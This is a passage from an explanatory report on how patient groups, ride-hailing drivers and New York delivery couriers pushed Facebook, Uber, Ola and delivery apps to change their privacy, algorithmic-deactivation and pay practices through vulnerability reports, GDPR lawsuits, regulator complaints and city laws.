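Before the change, one of Facebook's help pages said that "anyone" could see the members of a closed group, and EFF's guide said the same. Facebook was right in the narrow sense that the software worked as designed and nobody had to break into anything. But a woman who read the help page would not have learned that a marketer could copy 10,000 names at once, along with each person's workplace. Facebook's terms of service prohibited that kind of automated collection. The word "closed" also led people to expect more privacy than they had. Facebook partly conceded this in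 its June reply, which called any confusion about membership "an unfortunate situation".

The patients had found a bad design rather than a software error. The danger was just as great, but a security team could easily dismiss this kind of problem.

### Did the patients cause the change?

Evidence that Facebook was already tightening access to groups supports its second claim. In April 2018, weeks before the report, Facebook (2018) announced that apps would no longer be able to get a group's member list. On June 20, it told Trotter that its Groups team was exploring changes to membership and privacy controls, and that this work was "ongoing". It later told The Verge that it had already received significant feedback about membership privacy. Three days is very little time to alter every closed group on Facebook, so engineers had probably prepared the new setting before the patients objected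 on June 26.

However, the April restriction had not solved the problem that the patients reported. It applied to apps that request data through Facebook's official interface, but a browser extension can read whatever Facebook displays to the user. The lists remained exposed until Facebook stopped displaying them in late June, a month after receiving the patients' report and nine days after declining to promise a fix. The timing, and the fact that the change addressed the problem they had reported, suggest that the patients prompted it.

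Press coverage of the flaw does not explain the change. The Verge dates the change to late June, before CNBC published its report, although the same article says Facebook appeared to have acted in the wake of that report. Trotter told CNN that Facebook "only restricts privacy after they are being criticized publicly", but his own timeline does not quite fit that claim in this case. Still, Facebook was under heavy public criticism over Cambridge Analytica at the time, and it knew that people who report a flaw privately often publish it later.

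Facebook's denial is weak evidence because the company had a legal reason to make it. Agreeing that the report exposed a security flaw would have strengthened the patients' argument that Facebook owed thousands of women formal notice of a breach. FTC rules allowed penalties of up to $43,280 per violation. Roni Zeiger, who led Facebook's health strategy, told CNN that "useful" feedback from Downing and others had motivated much of his team's work, though he declined to answer specific questions about the flaw.

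The most likely explanation is that Facebook was already considering the change after Cambridge Analytica and that the patients' report made it happen sooner. Shoot (2018), in *Facebook Closes Loophole That Revealed Personal Data of People in ‘Closed’ Groups*, goes further and says that the women's complaints finally caused Facebook to act. The public evidence doesn't establish that, but it does make Facebook's claim that the group played no part hard to believe. Only the company's internal messages from that June could settle the matter.

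Vulnerability reporting falls somewhere between consultation and public warning. Any user can file a report without an invitation from the company. The report also creates a dated record, which is why this case can be reconstructed almost day by day. But the company decides what counts as a vulnerability. Downing also needed Trotter, who knew how to confirm the problem and present it to a security team, and most support groups don't have someone like that to call.

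### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

In December 2018 Trotter and a lawyer, David Harlow, sent the FTC a 43-page complaint. They argued that Facebook's groups were *personal health records* under FTC rules because Facebook encouraged patients to share medical information in them. A company that offers such records must tell users when outsiders obtain their data without permission. Facebook had told no one in BRCA Sisterhood about Trotter's download. The complaint also accused Facebook of deceiving users about how private the groups were.

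Facebook argued that belonging to a health group does not disclose anything about a person's health. This is hard to defend for a group that admits only women with certain mutations, but more reasonable for one that also welcomes relatives, nurses and researchers. David Holtzman, a privacy attorney quoted in the article that Winant reposted, said the patients faced "a significant hurdle" in showing that Facebook groups met the definition of a personal health record. The charge of deception did not depend on that definition.

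Two House committee leaders took up the complaint in February 2019 and demanded a briefing from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Their letter, which Frank Pallone's office published in *E&C Leaders Demand Briefing from Facebook* (2019), said that people had used member lists to harass group members and that insurers might have used information from the groups. Downing and Trotter were more cautious, telling CNN that the data had been accessible for years without naming any company that had taken and sold it on a large scale. Gizmodo reported that Facebook responded to Congress's concerns by saying it "is not an anonymous platform".

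The FTC confirmed that it had received the complaint but did not publicly rule on it. In July 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion in a settlement prompted by the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The settlement resolved all consumer-protection claims that the agency knew of before June 12, 2019. The patients had filed six months before that date, so it probably resolved their claims too. Public Citizen's lawyers cited Downing and Trotter in a brief arguing that the fine might be inadequate. The government replied that the settlement did address health information, because it required Facebook to write a privacy review for any new or modified product involving such information. A federal judge approved the settlement but called Facebook's alleged conduct "stunning" and "unscrupulous", according to EPIC's *In re Facebook*.

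This gave regulators something to enforce in future, but it did not get the women in BRCA Sisterhood a breach notice or a decision on whether Facebook had been required to send one.

### Anonymous questions and new names

Facebook made two more changes in 2019. That spring it introduced a type of group for health support, in which a member could send a question to an administrator, who would post it without her name. Advisory Board (2019) presented this as a response to the privacy problems, and The HIPAA Journal attributed it directly to the complaint. Given these accounts and Zeiger's comment, the patients' influence on anonymous posting is better supported than their influence on the member lists. The feature hides a woman's identity from other members, but not from the administrator or Facebook. Downing wrote that her group would rather not be "appeased with shiny new features".

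Then in August Facebook renamed its group types. Closed groups became "private" and "visible", and secret groups became "private" and "hidden" (The Next Web, 2019). Administrators had the same choices as before, but the new names distinguished who can find a group from who can see inside it. That was a sensible remedy for the confusion that had misled the patients, although no public evidence links the change to their complaint.

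Downing, Trotter and others had meanwhile founded the Light Collective, a nonprofit that helps online patient groups protect themselves. It grew out of a March 2019 meeting in Washington and published guides on privacy and fair partnerships. More than 30 leaders of Facebook health groups, which had over 50,000 members in total, answered Downing's call for others who felt trapped.

### Tracking patients outside the groups

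With the member lists hidden, Facebook could still learn in other ways that someone was at risk of cancer. One is through a *tracker*, which is code from an outside company that a website loads with its own pages. If a woman reads about genetic testing on a site with a Facebook tracker, the code can send a record of the visit to Facebook, which may be able to match it to her account and use it to choose her ads.

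Eric Perakslis, a former chief information officer of the Food and Drug Administration, told CNN that he saw merit in Downing and Trotter's concerns. In *Health Advertising on Facebook* (2022), he and Downing later examined the marketing and website tracking code of five companies that sell services to cancer patients and are active where those patients gather on social media. They concluded that the companies and Facebook were exchanging patients' browsing data without the patients' permission, both for advertising and to find new customers. They reported their findings to the companies, much as Downing and Trotter had done with Facebook.

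Five companies chosen for their presence in one patient community can't show how common the practice was. A larger investigation that June found Facebook's tracker on hospital websites, collecting details of appointments, prescriptions and health conditions. Afterwards, 28 hospitals removed the tracker or stopped it from sending patient information, according to The Markup's *Meta Faces Mounting Questions from Congress on Health Data Privacy* (2022). The Markup's journalists, who named the hospitals and then rechecked their sites, deserve most of the credit for those changes.

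The legal argument in the patients' complaint eventually had some success against a different company. In February 2023 the FTC enforced its health breach rule for the first time, against GoodRx, a drug-discount service that had shared health information with Facebook and other companies without telling its users.

### What protects the lists now

Facebook has kept the 2018 change. Its *Privacy Matters* (2020) confirmed that only members of a private group could see who else was in it. *New Facebook Update Gives Group Admins More Flexibility While Protecting Member Privacy* (2025), from Facebook's parent company, Meta, stated that people could see the member list once an administrator had approved them. That update also allowed administrators to make a private group public, which could have exposed everyone who had joined in confidence. According to Gulf News' *Facebook lets private Groups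 go public while keeping past posts private*, however, only administrators and moderators can see the full member list of a converted group, and the other administrators have three days to cancel the conversion.

Meta chose this protection and could still change it. Anyone with a Facebook account can easily check the setting by looking up a group they don't belong to, but what apps can see is much harder to monitor. In November 2019, Facebook disclosed that some apps had kept their access to group members' information a year and a half after the company said it had cut them off (Papamiltiadis, 2019, *Changes to Groups API Access*). Facebook said that roughly 100 outside partners might have had this access and that it had seen no evidence of abuse.

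The setting also does not protect members from one another. Trotter warned in September 2019 that someone could use a fake account to join a health group and then collect members' names. Facebook declined to comment on the warning, but said it was getting better at finding fake accounts. In a group like BRCA Sisterhood, much of the protection therefore depends on volunteer administrators, who have to decide whether each woman asking to join is who she says she is.

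## Ride-hailing drivers and dismissal by algorithm

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and its Indian competitor Ola manage drivers largely through an app, which offers them trips, sets fares and records where they go. The companies also use software to detect fraud, such as taking a needless detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. When a company decides that a driver has cheated, it can close the driver's account. This is known as *deactivation*, and it amounts to dismissal because the driver can no longer log in to work.

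In 2020, drivers in Britain, Portugal and France began to challenge deactivations that they believed software had decided. Unlike the women in BRCA Sisterhood, who were dealing with Facebook member lists that anyone could look up, the drivers could see neither the software nor the evidence against them. They used European data protection law to seek access to both.

### How drivers lost their accounts

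According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber told the Amsterdam courts that its software flagged possible fraud and that it closed an account only if two members of its risk team agreed. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes one driver whom Uber dismissed after its systems detected irregular trips, and another whom it accused of using software to manipulate the app. Uber gave them no further explanation and no right of appeal.

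Ola gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile that influenced which trips it offered them. UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of 'Ride Hailing apps' and their drivers* reports that another system declared some trips invalid and deducted money from drivers' pay without a person checking first.

A driver wrongly flagged for fraud can lose their income overnight, perhaps with a car loan still to pay. Drivers told the court in the Ola case that licensing authorities consider their record and conduct, so an accusation of fraud could also put their license at risk. It makes sense to treat a false flag as a safety failure, because a defect in the company's system harms an innocent person and the company could prevent it with better checks.

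False flags are also hard to avoid, because most drivers are honest. Suppose that 100 of a company's 10,000 drivers are cheating, and that its software flags 95 of them but also flags 2 percent of the honest drivers, or 198 people. About two thirds of the flagged drivers would be innocent, and a reviewer who approved every flag would dismiss all 198 innocent drivers.

### Two rights under data protection law

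The British App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) organized most of the litigation. Two of its leaders, James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, had already taken Uber to the UK Supreme Court, which ruled in February 2021 that drivers were entitled to the minimum wage and holiday pay. Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain and use the data companies hold about them, supported the claims. The drivers sued in Amsterdam because both companies ran their European business through Dutch subsidiaries.

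The drivers' claims relied on two rights in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. The first is the right to access one's personal data, including useful information about the logic behind automated decisions.

The second right protects people from solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. It has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A company can't avoid the rule by adding a token human reviewer. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that, under European regulators' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

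### The rulings of 2021

The drivers won their first and most complete victory in a default judgment that Zwenneblog (2022) dates to 24 February 2021. The Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber's dismissal decisions were solely automated, annulled them, gave Uber one week to restore the drivers' accounts and ordered it to pay €3,536.89 in costs. This was also the drivers' least secure victory, because the court had not heard a defense from Uber, and Uber said it would contest the order.

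On 11 March the same court decided three claims that the companies had defended, and Uber did much better. The court accepted that people had played a meaningful part in Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers, and that its system for matching drivers with passengers did not count as automated decision-making in the legal sense. Uber still had to give drivers data about their alleged fraud and their individual ratings.

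Ola fared worse. The court ordered it to hand over the data behind its fraud scores and earnings profiles, and found that its pay deductions were solely automated decisions. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to such decisions.

Ola argued in court that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they and their union wanted the data for disputes over employment status. The court ruled that people do not have to give a reason for requesting their data, and that having a second purpose is not abuse. A union can therefore encourage its members to request their data and use what they receive in a campaign or a lawsuit.

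### Why the appeal court called Uber's review symbolic

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in all three cases and granted most of the drivers' requests, but rejected one driver's.

| Issue | District court, March 2021 | Court of appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's dismissals for fraud | People played a meaningful part | Human review was little more than symbolic, so Uber had to explain the decisions |
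| How Uber matched drivers with trips and set prices | Matching was not an automated decision in the legal sense | Uber had to explain both |
| Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles | Ola had to hand over the data behind them | Ola also had to explain how they worked |

Uber maintained that at least one member of its risk team in Krakow had manually investigated each case. But the drivers had no personal contact with the team and no chance to put their side. Uber also could not cite examples or figures for cases in which staff had talked to a driver after a warning and a temporary block before deciding whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, the London chambers of a barrister who advised Ekker, stresses that this conclusion overturned the lower court's finding.

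The judges found that Uber had not shown that the Krakow team made a difference, though they did not find that the team was fictitious. Whether reviewers make a difference is a more useful test than whether a human was present. In the example of the 10,000 drivers, a team that spoke to everyone flagged and cleared most of them would be changing the outcome for those drivers, but if it cleared nobody, it would only be approving the software's decisions. A company that keeps records can easily show how often its reviewers overrule the software.

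Uber and Ola also argued that explaining their fraud detection would reveal trade secrets and help cheats evade detection. This worry is reasonable, since a driver who knows exactly how long a detour triggers a flag can stay just below the limit. Dutch law lets a company refuse access to protect the rights of others, but only as far as necessary and proportionate. The court held that withholding everything was neither, because the companies could protect their secrets by giving a partial explanation.

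The companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and the weight of each "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. For instance, Uber might have to tell a driver that unusual routes counted for more than unfinished trips, without publishing its code or the exact thresholds.

Metikoš calls the judgments a partial victory. The Dutch court held that people are entitled to an explanation only if a decision was solely automated, whereas in 2020 the Austrian regulator had granted an explanation of a decision that was not. Under the Dutch ruling, a driver has no such right if software does most of the work but a person makes a real final decision. Companies that put people into the process therefore avoid both the restriction on automated decisions and the duty to explain, so it is important for courts to check what those people actually do.

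### Penalties for not explaining

Six months later, two of the drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, returned to court because Uber had still not explained their dismissals. On 5 October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day until it complied. The €584,000 is equivalent to 146 days of delay at that daily rate.

According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber supplied further information only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. It did not explain the profiling, factors or logic that led to the dismissals, and it again argued that the dismissals were not automated. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports Uber's statement that "very specific circumstances" caused the flags and that human teams reviewed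 the decisions. The judge suspected that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model.

She refused to cap the penalties, reasoning that they could give Uber enough incentive to comply. That seems doubtful, because a full year at €4,000 a day comes to €1.46 million, which Uber took in about every 17 minutes in 2025. A company that considers its fraud detection valuable could choose to pay rather than reveal how it works. No later ruling appears to have settled whether the two drivers got their explanation or how much Uber eventually paid.

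### What changed at Uber

The Amsterdam orders applied only to Uber's treatment of the drivers who had sued, although any driver could now cite them. The best evidence of a wider change comes from a separate complaint in France.

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, had helped the drivers request data about decisions affecting their work. The Dutch regulator took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

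The complaint eventually led to three fines. In December 2023 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €10 million for failing to properly inform drivers and give them access to their data. For example, the form for requesting data took too many steps to find in the drivers' app (decision reproduced by Privacy-Web, 2023). A fine of €290 million followed in 2024 for sending drivers' data outside the EU.

The third fine, in August 2026, was almost €825 million for automated deactivation. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the regulator found that Uber had temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, without any human involvement. The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that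 Uber "has now stopped the violations."

This is good evidence of an operational change because it comes from regulators, not the company. Uber disputes part of the account. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only a small number of drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud.

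The change may not fix the problem that the appeal court identified. The regulator fined Uber for decisions made without any human involvement, while the court objected to human review that did not seem to affect the outcome. Uber could end fully automated decisions by having an employee approve every flag, but that would recreate the kind of review the court objected to.

Uber's statements don't resolve this. Uber already said in 2021 that its processes had "meaningful human involvement". In August 2026 it said that its policies provided for human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. A working appeal would improve on what the drivers in the Amsterdam cases described. But Uber has not said how often its reviewers overrule the software, and nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the process.

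The French drivers and the groups that helped them have the strongest claim to have caused the change, since the regulator traces its investigation to their complaint. ADCU's lawsuits had publicly challenged the same practices, and lawyers for any company using similar software would have noticed, but no public evidence connects the lawsuits to a particular change at Uber. The result contrasts with Brendel and colleagues' finding that NGOs' complaints almost never led to enforcement. These complainants had data from inside the system and a law that prohibited what they described, though the fine for automated deactivation still took six years.

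Uber's 825 million euro fine may not survive. The company has appealed it and is still contesting the previous two. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis finding that courts have annulled, or companies are challenging, close to 40 percent of all GDPR fines by value. The law could weaken too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rule on solely automated decisions so that a company could use one even where a human could have made the decision. Britain went further with an act passed in 2025, which permits most such decisions as long as people are told about them, can contest them and can get a human to intervene.

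The drivers' victory over Ola now affects almost nothing the company does in Europe, because Ola left Britain in April 2024, when it closed its overseas ride-hailing business to focus on India. Drivers at other companies can still rely on the court's reasoning about fraud scores and trade secrets.

### From single files to a collective claim

Worker Info Exchange has since moved on from dismissals to pay. A foundation it set up, Stichting WIE International, is suing Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries, including Britain, France and the Netherlands. Booth (2026), in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, reported the launch in September. The foundation argues that Uber uses solely automated decisions to assign trips and set the driver's pay for each one. It wants Uber to stop, compensate the drivers and destroy the personal data used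 to train the software.

Drivers obtained their trip records through the right of access, and the consultancy Oxera used the records to estimate how much the pay system had cost them. According to Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, 48 percent of the Dutch drivers in the data earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In Britain, two thirds lost an average of £5,337.

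These are provisional estimates that the claimant paid for. Drivers who felt underpaid may also have been more likely to request their records, which would make the losses look more common than they are. Uber has the complete data and could show it if the sample were skewed in this way. The drivers would have had no estimate for Uber to answer without the access requests.

### Employment status

Drivers can bring data-rights claims whether or not they are employees, which has become more important since January 2026. The Dutch union federation FNV argued that Uber's drivers were employees and that the taxi industry's collective agreement covered them. In September 2021 the Amsterdam District Court agreed, describing Uber's control through algorithms as a "modern relationship of authority" (Toh, 2021, *Another win for workers*).

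The Court of Appeal reversed this on 27 January 2026. It found that the drivers in the case were entrepreneurs, pointing out that they invested in their own cars, chose their hours, could turn down trips, bore financial risk and in many cases worked for several platforms. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) notes that employment status depends on each person's circumstances, so some Uber drivers could still be employees. But the ruling makes it much harder for a union to win employment rights for all of them at once. It is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the findings on deactivation, because a driver who is free to turn down trips can still depend on software that can shut the account.

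### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to presume that a person is an employee when the facts indicate control by the platform, although the platform can rebut this. Most of its rules on *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work, also cover self-employed people. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

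Several of these rules go further than what the drivers won in Amsterdam.

| | GDPR, as the Amsterdam courts applied it | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | Software cannot decide alone, with some exceptions | A human must decide |
| Explanation | Only for solely automated decisions | For any decision that an automated system makes or supports |
| Deadline for reasons | One month after the driver asks, or up to three in complex cases | By the day a suspension or closure takes effect, in writing |
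| Review | Drivers can contest a solely automated decision | The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks |
| Checking the system | A regulator or court, usually after a complaint | The platform must evaluate its effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives |

The words "or supports" would close the gap that worried Metikoš, since a platform would owe an explanation even if a person made the final decision. The directive also requires reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to override the software. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict whether someone will join a union. These rules don't guarantee that a reviewer will consider a case carefully, but written reasons give a driver something specific to dispute.

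An EU directive does not bind companies until member states write it into national law, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 states met it, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. About half of the others were debating bills at the start of December, while France was still drafting one.

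Germany's upper house had recently asked the government for a draft law and proposed that food-delivery platforms employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the idea because these platforms often rely on subcontractors. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing labor law. New York's food couriers avoided this wait by going to their city council.

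The Netherlands also missed the deadline, so an Uber driver there who loses their account must still rely on the GDPR. To get an explanation, the driver may have to prove that the human review was only symbolic.

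## New York food couriers and city law

In New York, apps such as Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub send restaurant orders to tens of thousands of couriers. Couriers on electric bicycles or mopeds make about two thirds of the deliveries. The companies treat couriers as independent contractors, so couriers have no right to the ordinary minimum wage or to compensation for injuries at work. Since 2021, couriers have persuaded the city to regulate how the apps offer work and how much the apps pay.

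### The dangers of the job

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) found 33 deaths among restaurant delivery workers between January 2020 and mid-October 2022, including 26 in crashes and five during robberies (*A Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers in NYC*, 2022). From January 2021 to June 2022, the rate was 30 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with seven in the city's construction industry in 2020. The comparison is rough because DCWP had to piece the deaths together from news stories, advocates and other agencies, and could confirm app work for only 11 of the 33 people.

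DCWP also surveyed couriers. Among those on e-bikes or mopeds, 29 percent had suffered an injury on the job that made them miss work, lose consciousness or get medical care. A third said someone had physically assaulted them while working. Both figures may be too high, because only 6.5 percent of couriers answered, and those with an injury to report had more reason to reply.

Most apps paid by the trip, which added to the danger by giving couriers a reason to hurry. Couriers also buy their own batteries, which cost about $550 and last around seven months. Damaged or poorly made lithium-ion batteries can catch fire, often while charging at home. DCWP's count of deaths at work includes none from such fires. In February 2024 the city began testing public charging at five sites for only 100 couriers.

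### From chat groups to the city council

During the pandemic, couriers began organizing on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram, according to Labor Notes' *Los Deliveristas Speak*. In October 2020 they took the name Los Deliveristas Unidos and presented six demands to the app companies. Michigan Public (2021) reports that robberies and injuries led Gustavo Ajche, a DoorDash courier, to help form the group. The Worker's Justice Project, a Brooklyn center that organizes immigrant workers, supported it. In April 2021 more than 2,000 couriers held up traffic in Times Square. The city council introduced a package of bills that spring and passed it on September 23.

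The table sets the demands, as listed in MIT Solve's *Worker's Justice Project*, beside what the city provided.

| Demand in 2020 | What couriers got from the 2021 laws |
|---|---|
| Access to restrooms | Use of the toilet at most restaurants where they collect food |
| Protective equipment | A free insulated food bag after six deliveries, but no safety gear |
| No punishment for refusing unsafe orders | Limits on distance, bridges and tunnels, which apps may not punish them for using |
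| Paid sick time | No leave |
| Hazard pay | No hazard pay, but a minimum pay rate |
| The right to organize, and protection from unfair termination | Protection only from retaliation for using the new rights |

The laws match the Deliveristas' demands closely enough that the group has a strong claim to have caused them. The NYC Food Policy Center attributes the bills to their activism. THE CITY (2022), a local news site, credits their demands together with its own reporting. The council also had a model to copy, since New York had set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers in 2019.

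### What the apps had to change

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 114* (2021), in effect since April 2022, requires the apps to let couriers set a maximum distance between the restaurant and the final drop-off, and refuse all bridges and tunnels or only particular ones. City of New York rules require these settings to take effect automatically, without company approval. If it starts to snow, for example, a courier can rule out the Brooklyn Bridge for one night and stop receiving offers that cross it.

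An app may not lower a courier's rating for rejecting a trip outside these limits. If it retaliates, it owes the courier $500 to $2,500 plus lost earnings. The maximum distance does not include the ride to the restaurant, according to DCWP's *Delivery Worker Laws*, so a courier with a two-mile limit may still be offered an order from a restaurant three miles away. Couriers who set short limits may also get fewer offers because fewer orders qualify.

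Couriers gained access to restaurant toilets in January 2022 under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 117* (2021). The law regulates the apps' contracts with restaurants, so the apps had to change those contracts rather than their software. A courier who is turned away may be entitled to $200.

Before a courier accepts a trip, the app must show the pickup address, the drop-off location, the estimated time and distance, the pay and any tip. The time estimate must allow the courier to complete the trip safely, and this requirement is the one aimed most directly at discouraging rushing. The city can refuse or revoke the license of an app that breaks the courier laws twice in two years.

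### How the minimum pay rate works

Another of the 2021 laws required DCWP to study couriers' pay and set a minimum by January 2023. The study found that couriers earned $7.09 an hour from the apps and another $7.09 in tips, before expenses of $3.06 an hour. The minimum, not counting tips, has risen in stages from $17.96 an hour to $22.13, the rate since April 2026.

Companies can choose between two ways of paying it. Suppose an app's couriers spend 60,000 hours on trips in a week and another 40,000 logged in and waiting for orders, which DCWP calls *on-call time*. Under the standard method, the app must pay its couriers at least $22.13 an hour for all 100,000 hours, or $2,213,000 in total. Each courier is guaranteed that rate only for time on trips, so one who rode for 30 hours and waited for 20 must receive at least $663.90. After paying the guaranteed rate for all 60,000 trip hours, the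 app can divide the remaining $885,200 among its couriers as it likes.

Under the alternative method, the app pays only for time on trips, at a higher rate of about $36.88 an hour ($22.13 divided by 0.6). The same courier would receive $1,106.50. The total bill would again be $2,213,000, because couriers in this example spend 60 percent of their time on trips. An app can normally use this method only in weeks when that share is at least 53 percent, so it can't keep large numbers of couriers waiting unpaid.

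Before the rule, Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub paid couriers mainly by the trip, so a waiting courier cost them little or nothing. DCWP noted in its study that having many idle couriers even helped the companies, because someone was then more likely to accept a low offer.

Uber Eats, DoorDash, Grubhub and Relay, a smaller delivery company, sued in July 2023, days before the rule was due to take effect. They lost in September and again on appeal in November, and the city began enforcing the rate against the three largest companies on December 4. Relay delayed enforcement against itself until July 2025.

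### Hidden tips and restricted log-ins

That same week, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved their tipping prompts in New York from the checkout to a less visible screen shown only after ordering. DCWP's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut* reports that the average tip fell from $3.66 to $0.93 per delivery within a week. On apps that still offered tipping at checkout, the average was $2.17. Those apps may attract different customers, but tips fell 75 percent so quickly that moving the prompts was almost certainly the cause.

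The companies had also raised their service fees. According to Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026), moving the tip made the upfront price look lower. A representative of the Worker's Justice Project told Documented that the companies were hiding the tipping option "as punishment for minimum pay".

Streetsblog NYC (2024) reported that DoorDash and Grubhub also restricted when couriers could work and ranked them, and that some couriers said the confusing rules kept them from reaching the minimum rate. Companies have a good reason to limit how many couriers are waiting for orders, because the pay rule makes waiting time expensive. Both companies were probably within the law, which does not regulate the shifts an app offers or the number of trips.

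### Earnings, hours and orders

The apps must send DCWP data every month. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption* (2025) compares weekly averages from shortly before enforcement began with those from spring 2025.

| Weekly average, all covered apps | July–September 2023 | April–June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers making at least one trip | 75,865 | 71,404 | −6% |
| Hours on trips | 814,692 | 1,026,401 | +26% |
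| Hours on call | 1,050,727 | 260,349 | −75% |
| Deliveries | 2,632,903 | 3,270,585 | +24% |
| Pay from apps per hour | $5.05 | $21.04 | +317% |
| Tips per hour | $5.43 | $2.99 | −45% |
| Total earnings per hour | $10.48 | $24.03 | +129% |

Hourly earnings more than doubled, mainly because couriers spent much less of their logged-in time waiting. Earnings per hour on a trip rose by only about a quarter, from $24 to $30. Couriers may still be waiting for work when the app won't let them log in, but those hours no longer appear in the data. The couriers' combined earnings don't depend on how waiting time is counted, and they rose 58 percent, from $19.5 million to $30.9 million a week.

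Couriers received $17.6 million more a week in pay, but the apps' changes to tipping cut their tips by $6.3 million a week, or about 36 cents for every extra dollar of pay.

DCWP's regular reports do not count injuries, so they cannot show whether the job has become safer. Couriers made 80 percent more deliveries per logged-in hour after the rule, but they made about 3.2 deliveries per hour of trip time both before and after it, so the increase came from less waiting rather than faster riding. Being paid for time rather than trips should also give couriers less reason to hurry, unless an app gives its fastest couriers more work.

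### Did the pay rate cost jobs?

Uber called the law a "job killer" in 2024, citing a drop of 12,000 couriers. DCWP's *Restaurant Delivery App Data* shows a larger fall by the end of that year, when 23 percent fewer couriers made trips each week than a year earlier. However, these figures count couriers once for each app they work for. A courier who gets enough work from one app has less reason to use another, so the count can fall even if nobody stops working as a courier. By spring 2025, the count was only 6 percent below its 2023 level.

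Some people have probably still lost work, especially those who used to log in occasionally. The number who logged in during a week but made no trips fell from about 31,000 to 2,400. They had earned nothing that week, but they had been able to look for work. *From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup*, a 2026 paper from the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, also describes a smaller workforce with higher earnings and less idle time. The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened but disagree about whether the benefits justified the losses.

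The companies' warnings about cost were partly right. Under the new pay rate, pay per delivery rose by $4.70. Higher fees for customers and restaurants covered $2.58 of that, and the companies absorbed the rest, so the amount they kept after paying couriers fell from $6.48 to $4.37 per delivery. But customers paid slightly less in fees and tips combined, because their fees rose by $2.06 while the average tip fell by about $2.67.

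That makes it hard to judge how customers would have reacted to the full cost. Orders grew by 24 percent, but part of that may be seasonal, because New Yorkers order less in summer and the earlier figures cover July to September. The NYC Mayor's Office's *New Report Shows Mayor Adams, Commissioner Mayuga Deliver for Delivery Workers* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, and it shows growth of 8 percent. There is little evidence in these data that the rule badly damaged the companies' business, though they could reasonably argue that orders would have grown faster without it.

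### Closing the gaps

The Worker's Justice Project worked with a council member on a tipping law, and the council passed one in 2025. Uber Eats and DoorDash sued to block it, but the city has enforced it since January 26, 2026. Apps must let customers tip before or during checkout and offer an option of at least 10 percent. DCWP's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers’ tips* (2026) found that the average tip rose from $1.18 per delivery in the four weeks before enforcement began to $2.29 in the four weeks after, with no discernible effect on orders. This comparison was a better test of customers' reaction because tips were no longer falling to offset the fees.

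Tips are still well below their 2023 level. DCWP says Uber Eats and DoorDash have at times set default tips below 10 percent in New York and higher ones elsewhere, which the law does not forbid. Even so, by July 2026 couriers were earning an average of $27.32 an hour, including tips.

The council also extended the minimum rate to about 26,000 grocery couriers at apps such as Instacart, overriding the mayor's veto. DCWP must set a rate for all delivery apps in 2027. This wider coverage makes it harder for a company to escape the rules by changing what it delivers, but new apps can still try. In July 2026, Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery workers* carried reports that an app called Motoclick was evading the pay law and that the city was moving to ban it.

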